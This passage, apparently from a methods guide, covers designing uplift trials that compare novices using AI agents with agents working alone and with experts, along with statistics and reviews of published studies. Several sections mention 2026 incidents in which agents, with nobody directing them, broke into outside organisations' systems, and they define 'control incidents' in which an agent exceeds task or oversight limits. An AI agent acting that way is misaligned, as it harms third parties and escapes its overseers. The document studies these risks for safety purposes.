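The log may also determine how others classify an incident. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary US practices, published in October 2026, that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, when no operator or attacker directed it. In an uplift trial, the participant is an operator. If a novice types "find any way in" and the agent attacks a real company, it is unclear whether the novice directed the attack. Keeping the exact words, and asking the participant soon afterwards what they meant, gives an investigator evidence on that question.

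### Debriefing and publication

Staff should begin the debriefing by asking participants, before explaining anything, whether the agent did anything unexpected or anything they wouldn't have allowed. Comparing the answers with the log shows how often novices noticed such actions, which the 2026 incidents can't show because no novices were present.

Staff can then explain which systems were simulated, reveal any deception in the design, and tell participants about actions the agent took in their name. Someone whose agent attacked a real system may feel responsible and deserves a plain account of why it happened. Until the trial ends, staff should withhold details that would help later participants.

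If the agent has affected an outsider, the trial team should tell them before publishing. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July, though it had reached only two by the time it published. Neither had noticed the break-in. AISI's agents had acted on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. AISI told GitHub before publishing and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. A trial team should list its contacts in advance, including someone who can act at a weekend.

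Publishing everything could spread a working method of attack, but publishing too little makes the result useless. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Three of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed will probably never appear, because of security or commercial concerns. The interviewees propose releasing different amounts of detail to different audiences, which for a trial with agents might look like this:

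| Audience | What to release |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Arms, sample sizes, time limits, model version, which safeguards were off, results for each arm, number of stops and reasons for them |
| Vetted researchers, under agreement | Task materials, scoring code, redacted logs |
| The affected organisation, and whoever can fix the fault | The steps the agent took against that organisation's systems |
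| Nobody outside the team | Working credentials, participants' identities |

Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved, but promised to release a lightly redacted one from the run that produced the harmful package. Near misses should also be made public, in general terms. The Eurasia Review article recommends that each report state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the team contained it and what effects followed. A trial team could publish all of that without describing how the agent got past the boundary.

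## Running the agent-alone and expert baselines

The incidents of 2026 happened in runs with no participant present, so agent-alone runs need the same containment as sessions with novices. The other controls should also be identical, or they will account for part of the difference between the agent arm and the agent-alone runs. If a specialist reviews certain actions in the agent arm, someone should review them in the agent-alone runs too, with the same delays.

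### Matching the conditions

The agent-alone baseline can use the same specification sheet as the agent arm. The model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, spending cap and safeguards stay the same, and each run starts from a clean copy of the practice machine that participants use. The runs should take place in the same weeks as the participants' sessions, in case the developer changes the model.

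Agent-alone scores can vary widely with the model and the agent used. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university hacking competition. Participants could use an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same 17 newly written challenges, with the same models and challenge descriptions. The best agent, running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for about $95 in fees. Only one human team scored higher. With the weaker Haiku 3.5 model, the same agent scored 1,100. Claude Code scored 4,600 with Sonnet 4.5, but two agents built for such competitions did much worse, partly because their fixed tools couldn't adapt to unexpected problems.

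The best agent and most of the teams used different tools, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the participants hurt performance. The agents ran commands themselves, while participants typically ran the assistant's suggestions by hand and pasted back the output. Half of these exchanges took less than 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands after reviewing them. An arm in which participants operate an agent would remove most of this relaying, so comparing it with the agent alone would come closer to isolating the person's contribution.

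The number of attempts has to match too. Tang and colleagues gave each agent up to three attempts per challenge, with a higher spending cap each time ($3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5). This is fair in a hacking competition, where the agent can stop as soon as it finds a valid answer. An agent writing a plan can't tell in the same way when it has succeeded. If researchers score three plans and keep the best, they add a judgement that the novices didn't have. For such tasks, each run should submit one result, and if the spending cap allows several tries, the agent should choose among them itself.

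The baseline also needs a rule for hung processes, because nobody is there to notice them. In RAND's re-test, the researchers stepped in when a process hung. A program that restarts any process after, say, 20 minutes without output and logs each restart would be more repeatable.

The same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the agent-alone baseline needs many runs. If five of ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 24% to 76%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, it narrows to 40% to 60%. At $20 a run, 100 runs cost $2,000, which is little compared with the cost of recruiting participants. The team should fix the number of runs in advance and count every run it starts, including those that crash.

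### Who writes the opening instruction

The meaning of an agent-alone baseline depends on who writes the message that starts the run. The team can paste in the participants' task sheet word for word, collect instructions from real novices, or ask a specialist to write the message.

In the worked example with five groups, 60% of novices with the agent completed the exercise, and the agent alone completed it in 55% of attempts. If that 55% came from the task sheet, the other two policies might give results like these:

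| Opening instruction | Agent alone succeeds | Synergy ratio | What the baseline means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sheet, word for word | 55% | 1.09 | What anyone gets by pasting the task and waiting |
| Written by novices | 45% | 1.33 | What novices get if they walk away after one message |
| Written by a specialist | 75% | 0.80 | What the agent can do with skilled direction at the start |

The novices' result is 60% in every row, yet they seem to help the agent in two rows and hinder it in the third. A synergy ratio therefore can't be interpreted unless the report names the instruction policy.

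Pasting the task sheet is the easiest policy to repeat, because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing prompts. It is also realistic, since the most common strategy in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied was to give the assistant the full challenge text with a short request such as "solve this". But a sheet written for people may mislead a model. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, warned that GPT-4 was likely to misunderstand the goal of one task if people pasted in all of it without breaking it up. Attackers outside a trial also aren't given a clear statement of the task.

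Running the agent alone on instructions written by novices shows how well beginners put the task into words. Researchers can ask a separate group of volunteers to read the sheet and write one message, or they can reuse the opening messages from the agent arm. Reusing messages requires no extra recruitment and lets researchers compare each participant's result with what the agent achieves from that participant's opening message alone. If a participant succeeded but the agent succeeds in only three of ten runs from their opening message, what the participant did afterwards probably mattered. However, a participant may begin with "hello, what can you do?", which makes sense only as the start of a conversation, while volunteers who know they have a single message will write a fuller one.

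How users word their requests seems to matter. In the competition, users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their exchanges with the assistant, compared with 27% for users with less. Novice AI users also accounted for 91% of the cases in which the model's safeguards interfered, sometimes because they worded a request in a needlessly alarming way. However, participants reported their own experience, and the experienced ones may also have known more about hacking.

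A specialist's instruction to the agent should not name the weakness to look for. If it does, the specialist has already done part of the task, and the baseline measures an expert and an agent together. The specialist should develop the instruction on practice tasks, without seeing the trial's task, and then freeze it. General advice, such as asking the agent to test its result before finishing, is acceptable because a novice could copy it from a website.

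The task sheet is the best main baseline, and the novices' messages can serve as a second one because they take little effort to add. The specialist's version is worth adding when the decision concerns what people might do after the product has been on sale for a year.

### Answering the agent's questions

In the agent-alone baseline, the agent may stop to ask which file to use or whether to continue. If the run ends at the first question, it may count as a failure even though any participant would have typed "yes". But if a staff member answers freely, the baseline includes that person's knowledge.

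Researchers often use a second language model to play the user, but these simulated users have known faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from a standard test of customer-service agents. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users'. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which simulated users were predictable and cooperative. In an uplift trial, the model playing the novice might also know how to do the task, and its answers could contain hints.

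Fixed replies avoid this. When the task sheet answers a question, staff or a program can send the relevant sentence from it. Every other question gets the same message, such as "No one is available to answer. Use your best judgement and continue." After perhaps ten of these messages, the run ends and the researchers score the work as it stands. Permission requests should follow the same rule as in the agent arm.

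The log should record how often the agent asked questions and what they were about. If novices in the agent arm gave useful answers to the same questions, the effect of those answers belongs in the measured difference. If they mostly replied "whatever you think is best", the fixed message has barely affected the baseline's result. Telling the agent at the outset that nobody will reply would prevent most questions, but the baseline's instructions would then differ from those in the agent arm.

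### The biology study in which models beat their users

The biology study by Zhang and colleagues, a joint project of the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio, is the best-documented case of novices doing worse than the models they were using. Ten participants, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. Another 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI access or with the internet alone. The time limit was 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

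Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, since the paper describes its confidence interval that way, and an odds ratio is larger than a ratio of accuracies when accuracy rises. The gain varied widely between tasks. On one coding task, people with AI scored 78% and people without it 17%. On the longest task, the group with internet but no AI scored slightly higher (58% against 53%), a difference that could be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which they think reduced how much AI could help.

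The models working alone give a different picture of the same technology.

| Task set | Novices with AI models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench, practical research questions | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, short-answer questions | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best model |

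Zhang and colleagues think that novices failed to draw out the models' best answers and may also have relied on the models too little. In their study, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% were unsure what to believe when comparing answers from different models. They also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This correlation doesn't establish that a sceptical participant would have scored higher by deferring more, but that is plausible, because checking helps only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, as saying that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. These users may also fail to recognise good advice.

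Part of the gap may come from the choice of comparison. Participants could choose among several models of varying strength, so the fairest comparison is with the models' average score, weighted by how much participants used each one. Comparing participants with the best model is stricter, because researchers can identify that model only after seeing the scores. The mismatch is worse in the press figures. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a virology test on which the latest models alone score 55% to 61%, but the novices used older models.

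Other mismatches made the novices look better relative to the models tested alone. On the longest task, two of the four models refused most or all requests, and each refusal scored zero. The researchers had also accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions, so they graded people on seven criteria and models on ten.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only task set where novices clearly added something. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. But the researchers closed this task set early after participants found questions online. With only 18 questions and one participant on each, a few leaked answers could account for much of the advantage.

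### When novices subtract from an agent's performance

A chatbot's answer affects the result only if the user acts on it, whereas an agent produces a result even if the user does nothing after giving it the task. A novice does worse than the agent alone only by giving it a poor opening instruction, interrupting a run that was going well, adding a mistaken correction or handing in the wrong version. The gap between novices and the model alone may therefore be smaller with agents than it was with chatbots in the biology study. A trial can measure this gap by comparing the agent arm with agent-alone runs prompted with the task sheet and with the novices' own messages.

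In the agent arm, 45% of novices might succeed, while the agent alone succeeds in 70% of runs when given the task sheet. A developer who looked only at the novices would underestimate the risk, since learning not to interfere with the agent is much easier than learning to hack. For a safety decision, the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of what novices could soon do, but it only applies to people who start with a clear written task.

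Leaving the agent alone is good advice only while the agent is more reliable than the person at the task. If a novice is better than the agent at noticing one kind of error, such as a result that makes no sense in the real world, the ideal user would intervene only for that kind of error. People may be slow to learn when to intervene. In a trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with a 2024 chatbot, consultants who had used it for up to three hours were worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve.

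### Recruiting experts

Whether novices have reached "expert level" depends on the experts a team compares them with. A degree or job title is easy to check but may not reflect skill at the task. In the hacking competition, eight of the ten highest-scoring individuals had entered two or fewer such events before, although almost all of them reported at least moderate knowledge of the subject. A short practical test that resembles the trial's task without duplicating it is a better screen. The threat model should determine the standard. If the concern is that an agent replaces a hired specialist, the expert arm should contain people an attacker could plausibly have hired. A handful of world-class researchers would set the bar too high.

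Experts also have to make a serious effort. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a poorly supported human sample gives an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. They ask developers to report how much time experts had, how much they used and what resources were available to them, and suggest strong incentives such as payment for good performance. A flat fee gives specialists a reason to finish early. An hourly rate close to their usual earnings removes that incentive, and a bonus for a correct result rewards effort. Novices should be able to earn a bonus on the same terms.

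Experts should have the same time limit as novices and be allowed to submit early, and the researchers should record when each result met the standard. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices had up to 90 minutes per question on several tests, at least three times as long as the experts. The extra time may be why novices with AI outscored the experts on the virology test (28% to 22%) and the human pathogen test (41% to 31%), although they scored lower on the molecular biology test (25% to 33%).

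An expert arm without AI shows how far novices are from specialists working unaided. Specialists can use agents too, so a second expert arm with the agent is worth adding if the team can afford it. In the five-group example, 10% of novices succeeded with the internet and 60% with the agent, compared with 70% of experts without AI. If 95% of experts succeed with the agent, it has raised the success rate by 50 points for novices and 25 for experts, and the gap between the two groups has narrowed from 60 points to 35. If only 70% of experts succeed with the agent, it has added nothing to their own expertise, and the remaining failures may be due to the task itself.

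Joe Torres, who worked on Active Site's laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that good data are lacking on whether AI helps laboratory experts or skilled AI users more. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic found its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level biologists work much faster and write better protocols than colleagues with only the internet, but every protocol contained an error that would have made it fail. There is a hint that AI experience matters in the hacking competition, where 64% of participants with little hacking knowledge but much AI experience achieved intermediate to high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge. A team worried about agents might therefore add a small arm of experienced agent users with no training in the subject.

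### Consultants measured against data scientists

Before agents were common, a trial at BCG scored novices and specialists on the same tasks. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 of the firm's consultants to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, or to work without it. Of these, 573 began the experiment in spring 2024 and 487 completed it. Each consultant did two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes per task. The control group was trained in using search engines and programming websites, and the ChatGPT group in writing prompts. Separately, 44 of BCG's own data scientists did the tasks without AI, and their average score became the benchmark. ChatGPT could run code, which puts this trial on the second rung of the ladder of tool access.

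On the coding task, which was graded on correct steps, consultants with ChatGPT scored 14 percentage points below the data scientists, and consultants without it scored 63 points below. Of the 167 people with ChatGPT who submitted work, only five (about 3%) got the whole task right in the 90 minutes, and nobody in the control group did. Sack and colleagues, writing for BCG's research institute, reported the result as 86% of the data-scientist benchmark, which is true of the steps but could be mistaken for a completion rate.

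The two versions of the research paper also differ on whether novices had caught up with the experts. The earlier one concluded that consultants with ChatGPT coded as well as the data scientists, because the benchmark fell within the confidence interval of the consultants' scores. The later one, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, reports that the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the consultants performed as well as the experts. Finding no significant difference from a small group of experts doesn't establish that novices are equal to them. A team that wants to claim equality should state beforehand how small a gap would count as equal, such as 10 percentage points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin.

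BCG's trial had no model-alone runs. Its designers made tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong without a participant's help, which makes it easy to see where people improve on the model's answers but not where they make them worse. That was sensible for studying a workplace tool, but a safety trial designed this way would exclude the tasks that novices could now hand over completely.

### Who gained most in NeuroGrid

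In NeuroGrid, Hack The Box's competition of November 2025, 120 teams with agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved something, against 46% of the others. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* also compares teams at different places in the ranking:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed on solved challenges |
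|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times as high | 43% faster |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times as high | 186% faster |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times as high | 312% faster |

The press drew opposite lessons from the competition. SecurityBrief US ran a headline about agents hindering rookies, while Help Net Security reported that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in solve rate. Both fit the figures from Hack The Box, which announced the two findings in the same press release. The first is about speed and the second about the number of challenges solved.

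The company measured speed only among teams that solved a challenge, so the slower times of weaker teams with AI don't show that AI hindered them. As with the finishing times in RAND's chatbot trial, AI may have helped teams that would otherwise have given up to succeed late.

The solve rates of lower-ranked AI teams aren't novice solve rates, because a team's rank is partly a result of using AI. A beginner with a good agent may have finished in the top quarter. If the company took its percentiles within each group, the top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams. Ratios also exaggerate gains where few teams succeed. On the very easy challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%, a gain of about 24 points and a ratio of just over 2. On the easy ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a gain of about 14 points but a ratio above 3.

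Most importantly, the teams chose their own condition. Results from a later Hack The Box competition suggest that this may matter. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams in the company's 2026 event for corporate security teams had agent accounts, including 17 of the top 25. The company cautions that this doesn't prove that agents caused the better results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* observes that the people who brought agents were the ones who least needed help. If the same was true of NeuroGrid, some of the 3.2-fold advantage came from the teams' own skill rather than their agents. On the other hand, NeuroGrid may have attracted AI enthusiasts who knew little about security, in which case the figure would understate the agents' contribution.

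NeuroGrid also had no comparable runs of the same agents working alone, so it can't show whether the weaker teams helped or hindered their agents.

### Reading the three results together

The table below shows what a team can infer from the results of novices with the agent, the agent alone and experts without AI. The percentages are invented, and the agent works from the task sheet. These inferences hold only if novices with the internet rarely succeed, the conditions match and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

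| Novice with agent | Agent alone | Expert | What a team can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 80% | Novices can get the result by handing the task over. Automated runs may be enough to test the next model on similar tasks. |
| 70% | 40% | 75% | Novices add something useful, so automated runs alone would understate the risk. The session logs should reveal what they add. |
| 45% | 75% | 70% | Novices spoil some runs. The agent-alone rate is a better guide to what they could do after some practice. |
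| 30% | 30% | 80% | The agent's ability is the limit, and novices can't make up for its failures. An arm of experts with the agent would test whether specialists can. |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | Novice and agent may complement each other, but the team should first check the experts' time and pay, the screening of novices and any leaked answers. |
| 80% | 80% | 5% | The agent either does what specialists can't or exploits a flaw in the scoring. Someone has to read the logs before the team believes the result. |
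| 0% | 0% | 5% | The task is too hard to measure uplift. The team needs milestones or an easier task. |
| 98% | 98% | 95% | The task is too easy to show what a person adds or how a stronger model would differ. |

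## Sample size, analysis and how long a result stays valid

Differences between novices, agents and experts support conclusions only when they are larger than chance would produce. With 20 people per arm, a gap of 50 percentage points is convincing, but a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Before recruiting, researchers should decide the smallest difference the trial must be able to detect, because that largely determines how many people they need.

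### How many people each comparison needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Many fields accept 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% for trials of harmful uplift, with a 5% significance level, because overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. For two success rates, p1 and p2, the standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

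n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 1.645 from 95% power. Their squared sum is about 13. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% therefore takes 13 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225, or about 120 people per arm. At 80% power, 73 per arm would be enough.

Applying the formula to the earlier worked example shows how much the cost varies between comparisons.

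| Comparison | Success rates | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with agent and novice with internet | 60% and 10% | 18 |
| Novice with agent and novice with chatbot | 60% and 20% | 33 |
| Novice with chatbot and novice with internet | 20% and 10% | 325 |
| Novice with agent and expert | 60% and 70% | 585 |
| Novice with agent and agent alone | 60% and 55% | 2,535 |

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable in small groups, so a team planning for 18 people per arm should check that number by simulation and recruit extra people to allow for dropouts.

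Agent-alone runs need no participants, so adding more of them reduces the number of people needed in the last row. If the team ran the agent often enough to know its 55% success rate almost exactly, only the novices' results would vary, and the trial would need 13 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 people. With ten runs for every participant, the trial would need about 1,380 people and 13,800 runs. At $20 each, the runs would cost about $275,000.

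The primary comparison should therefore be between the agent arm and either the internet arm or the chatbot arm, whichever matches the decision. Few teams have the resources to test whether novices add five points to what the agent achieves alone. They can still publish an estimate of the gap, but with 40 novices and 400 agent-alone runs, its 95% confidence interval would extend about 16 points in each direction. Teams can study what novices contribute with fewer resources by replaying sessions with and without a participant's message.

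Many existing trials could detect only large effects. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. With two equal arms and a 5% success rate in the control arm, a study of that size would have 95% power only if AI raised the rate to at least about 30%. RAND's chatbot trial, with 157 participants, could have detected a rise from 5% to about 25% if the researchers had pooled all the skill tiers, but only larger rises within a single tier.

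The sample size needed to test an uplift threshold depends on both the ratio and the baseline rate. Vaccaro and colleagues use an uplift ratio of 5 as an example threshold. That could be a rise from 5% to 25%, which takes 77 people per arm to detect, or from 1% to 5%, which takes 467.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence for an effect should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. With 120 people per arm, the power to detect a rise from 5% to 20% would fall from 95% to 79% at this level, and restoring it would take 183 people per arm. The stricter level suits scientific claims that others will build on, but 0.05 is better for a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, who has more to lose from missing an effect.

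### Floors, ceilings and pilots

A larger sample does little to fix a floor or ceiling effect. A trial can give a clear result when the control arm is near zero, such as 0% against 60%. It fails when the agent arm is near zero too, or when most unaided novices succeed. If the agent nearly always succeeds without a novice's help, the trial can still measure uplift over internet access.

Benchmarks that test models without people have the same limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a single benchmark can miss even major differences in capability because it covers a narrow range of difficulty, and that models often saturate a benchmark within months. It proposes combining many benchmarks on one scale. A trial can do something similar with just an easy, a medium and a hard version of its task.

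Tasks can become too easy while a team is still building them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

A pilot should therefore use the newest model available and take place just before recruitment. Ten unaided novices and 20 agent-alone runs would be enough for a rough check, together with the few experts who test the difficulty:

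- If more than three of the ten novices succeed, the task is probably too easy to leave room for uplift.
- If the agent succeeds in fewer than five of the 20 runs, the team should add milestones or use the easier version.
- If the agent succeeds in more than 15, the team should use the harder version for any question about what the novice adds.
- If the experts fail too, the task may be impossible, or its instructions may be wrong.

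These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and a pilot this small can detect only large problems. If none of ten novices succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

A team can make a task harder by lengthening it, adding a defender who responds to intrusions, or hiding information that the agent must ask for. Keeping only the tasks on which the agent happened to fail would exaggerate what novices add. If the agent on its own scores near the maximum on every realistic version, the team already knows most of what it needs for the release decision and can do without a large trial.

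The logs of a trial may still be useful after its task has become too easy for the agents. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a model's capability can be predicted from transcripts of tasks it solved correctly, using older models with known capabilities for reference. Having judges compare pairs of transcripts predicted capability better than the baseline did. Other methods were less reliable, and simple features such as length did not predict it significantly better than the baseline. The result concerns models working alone, so it offers a way to rank agents but not to estimate uplift.

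### Chance in people and chance in runs

People differ in skill and persistence, and the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If each participant makes one attempt, the sample-size formula accounts for both sources of variation, because it needs only each arm's overall success rate. But that rate can't be used to tell which source matters more.

Suppose half of the novices with an agent succeed. If every novice has a 50% chance on each attempt, an attacker who tries four times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If half of the novices always succeed and the other half always fail, trying again doesn't help. A trial with one attempt per person can't distinguish these two cases, which have different implications for safety.

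Giving each person two tasks of equal difficulty can help separate luck from ability. If half of participants succeed at each task, about 25% will succeed at both when luck alone decides the outcome, and 50% will when ability alone does. Researchers should randomise the order of the tasks, since people learn how to direct an agent during the first.

Repeated tasks also add information, though less than the same number of new participants would. With n people and k tasks each, the effective number of independent attempts is

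effective attempts = n × k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different tasks. If 40 people do four tasks each and ρ is 0.3, the 160 attempts are worth about 84. An analysis that treated them as 160 separate people would produce a confidence interval more than a quarter too narrow. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and tasks each vary.

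Participants can also improve their luck by regenerating answers. In the hacking competition that Tang and colleagues studied, people with less experience of hacking and AI did this repeatedly in the hope of a good answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". All the regenerated answers belong to one attempt by one person, but the log should count them, because a participant who succeeds on the eighth answer has used more of the spending cap than one who succeeds on the first.

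### Showing that an effect is small

"No significant difference" can mean that AI made little difference or that the trial was too small to tell. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a P value of 0.759 for the gap in completion in the wet-lab trial. If LLMs had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about three quarters of such trials. The P value is not the probability that LLMs had no effect.

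Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for such results. Researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest effect that would not change the decision. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect above the margin and one to rule out an effect below its negative. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the entire 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive margins.

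The counts from the wet-lab trial give a 90% interval of about −8 to +5 percentage points for the effect of LLMs on completion. The trial would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points but fail one with a margin of 5. However, a 10-point margin is generous when only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded, because a completion rate two and a half times as high would still be within it.

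The floor effect also makes the equivalence test too easy to pass. If nobody can complete the task, both arms score zero and the confidence interval is narrow, even if the AI system would help on a more feasible task. Researchers who claim equivalence should therefore show that their task could have revealed an effect, for example by reporting that experts or a stronger agent completed it. Drug researchers call this ability to reveal an effect assay sensitivity.

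Equivalence tests also need large samples. Suppose a team wants to show that novices with an agent do about as well as the agent alone, so that automated runs can replace the next trial. If both succeed 60% of the time, the team would need about 310 novices to show equivalence within 10 percentage points with 95% power, even with unlimited agent runs.

### Pooling small trials

Bayesian methods combine the trial's data with a prior, which states how plausible different effects were beforehand. They give decision-makers a probability they can use directly, such as a 70% chance that the agent raises novices' success rate by more than 20 points. In a small trial this probability depends heavily on the prior, so the report should show the result under both a sceptical and a pessimistic prior.

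These methods also let several small trials or tasks inform one another. A hierarchical model moves each task's estimate towards the average of all the tasks:

pooled estimate = w × (task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average over tasks)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own estimate, and τ measures how much the true effects vary between tasks. Suppose uplift averages 20 points over several tasks, and one task shows 50 points with a standard error of 15. If τ is 10, the weight w on that task's own estimate is 0.31, and its pooled estimate is 29 points.

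If the 50 points were partly luck, 29 is the better estimate. But the agent may really be much better at that task, and pooling would then hide the result a safety team most needs to see. Researchers should also publish the separate estimates and retest any task that stands out. They should be especially careful about pooling across models, because a new agent may not resemble the old ones.

### Amazon's thresholds for material uplift

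A developer still needs a rule for turning estimates into a decision. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* defines who counts as a non-expert, which stages and scale of attack a study must cover, and what improvement counts as "material".

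The researchers tried the framework on an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for fictional attacks but never carried them out. Participants needed some relevant education, such as one college course, but could not have a degree in the field. The nuclear part had no minimum education requirement. One group used only the internet, and another used the model from the start. A crossover group wrote a plan with the internet on one day and revised it with the model the next. The researchers measured "generative uplift" by comparing the model group's plans with all the internet-only plans, and "revisionist uplift" by comparing the crossover group's two versions. Four to six specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

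Uplift is material if, on at least one score, the model's effect passes both of these tests for new plans and for revised ones:

- It is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons.
- It is at least 10% of the range of the score.

Only the radiological part of the study met this standard. Amazon added training data and content filters to address the problem, and reports that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

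The framework improves on earlier studies, many of which had no control group, by fixing thresholds in advance, not telling scorers which group each participant was in, and requiring a meaningful effect size. Several of its assumptions are less convincing than these design choices.

The rule can easily miss an effect of the size it is meant to detect. If the true effect is exactly 10% of the range, the measured effect will fall below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. Requiring the same result for new and revised plans lowers the chance of detection to about a quarter if the two comparisons are independent. Testing many scores raises the chance that one of them passes, but the Bonferroni correction cancels much of that increase. With 20 comparisons, the correction would require about two thirds more people for the same power. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections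 can hide real risks, and suggest publishing both corrected and uncorrected results.

The paper reports no power calculation. Each domain had about 45 people who used the model from the start and 90 who wrote internet-only plans. Groups that size give 95% power to detect a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, or about 0.85 after a correction for 20 comparisons. By the usual convention, these are medium to large effects, so the finding of "no material uplift" in the other three domains doesn't rule out a moderate uplift.

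Requiring uplift on both new and revised plans is hard to justify, because an attacker who gets substantial help writing a plan doesn't need help revising one. The researchers found significant effects in opposite directions in at least one domain, and they warn against measuring only one type of uplift. Reporting both is sensible, but uplift on either should be enough to trigger a closer look.

The comparison of revised plans has no proper control, because the crossover group had four more hours with its plans on the second day and the internet-only group didn't come back. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra time. Researchers could measure this by adding a fourth group that revises its plans with only the internet.

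A separate reliability criterion compares the specialists' estimates of a plan's chance of success with how often real plots succeeded. In the database, 3 of 42 radiological plots succeeded (7%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 19%. The two percentages also measure different things, because the database covers people who tried, while the specialists judged documents. This criterion considers only plans written with the model, so a model could exceed it without providing any uplift.

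Teams could adapt the framework to agents, but they would have to add runs in which the agent works alone, because an agent can write an entire plan and the scores would then reflect its work more than the novice's. A simpler decision rule would compare the confidence interval for uplift with the threshold. If the whole interval is above the threshold, the developer treats the model as dangerous. If the whole interval is below it, the developer can rely on the result for that task. If the interval contains the threshold, the trial is inconclusive, and the developer keeps its precautions until it has more data.

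### Why results age

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners in July and August 2025, before the models in RAND's re-test existed, and the practitioners already said that what they were studying kept changing. One said that comparison over time is very difficult because people will have become more familiar with LLMs six months later. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models change too, with newer ones no longer making several of the old mistakes. A published uplift figure therefore describes a combination of model, user and alternative that may no longer exist.

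If a model update reaches all participants at once during a trial, the comparison between arms may remain valid, but it estimates the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get the update, the treatment is no longer the same for everyone in the arm. Running all arms side by side in every week of the trial, and analysing the weeks before and after an update separately, reduces these problems.

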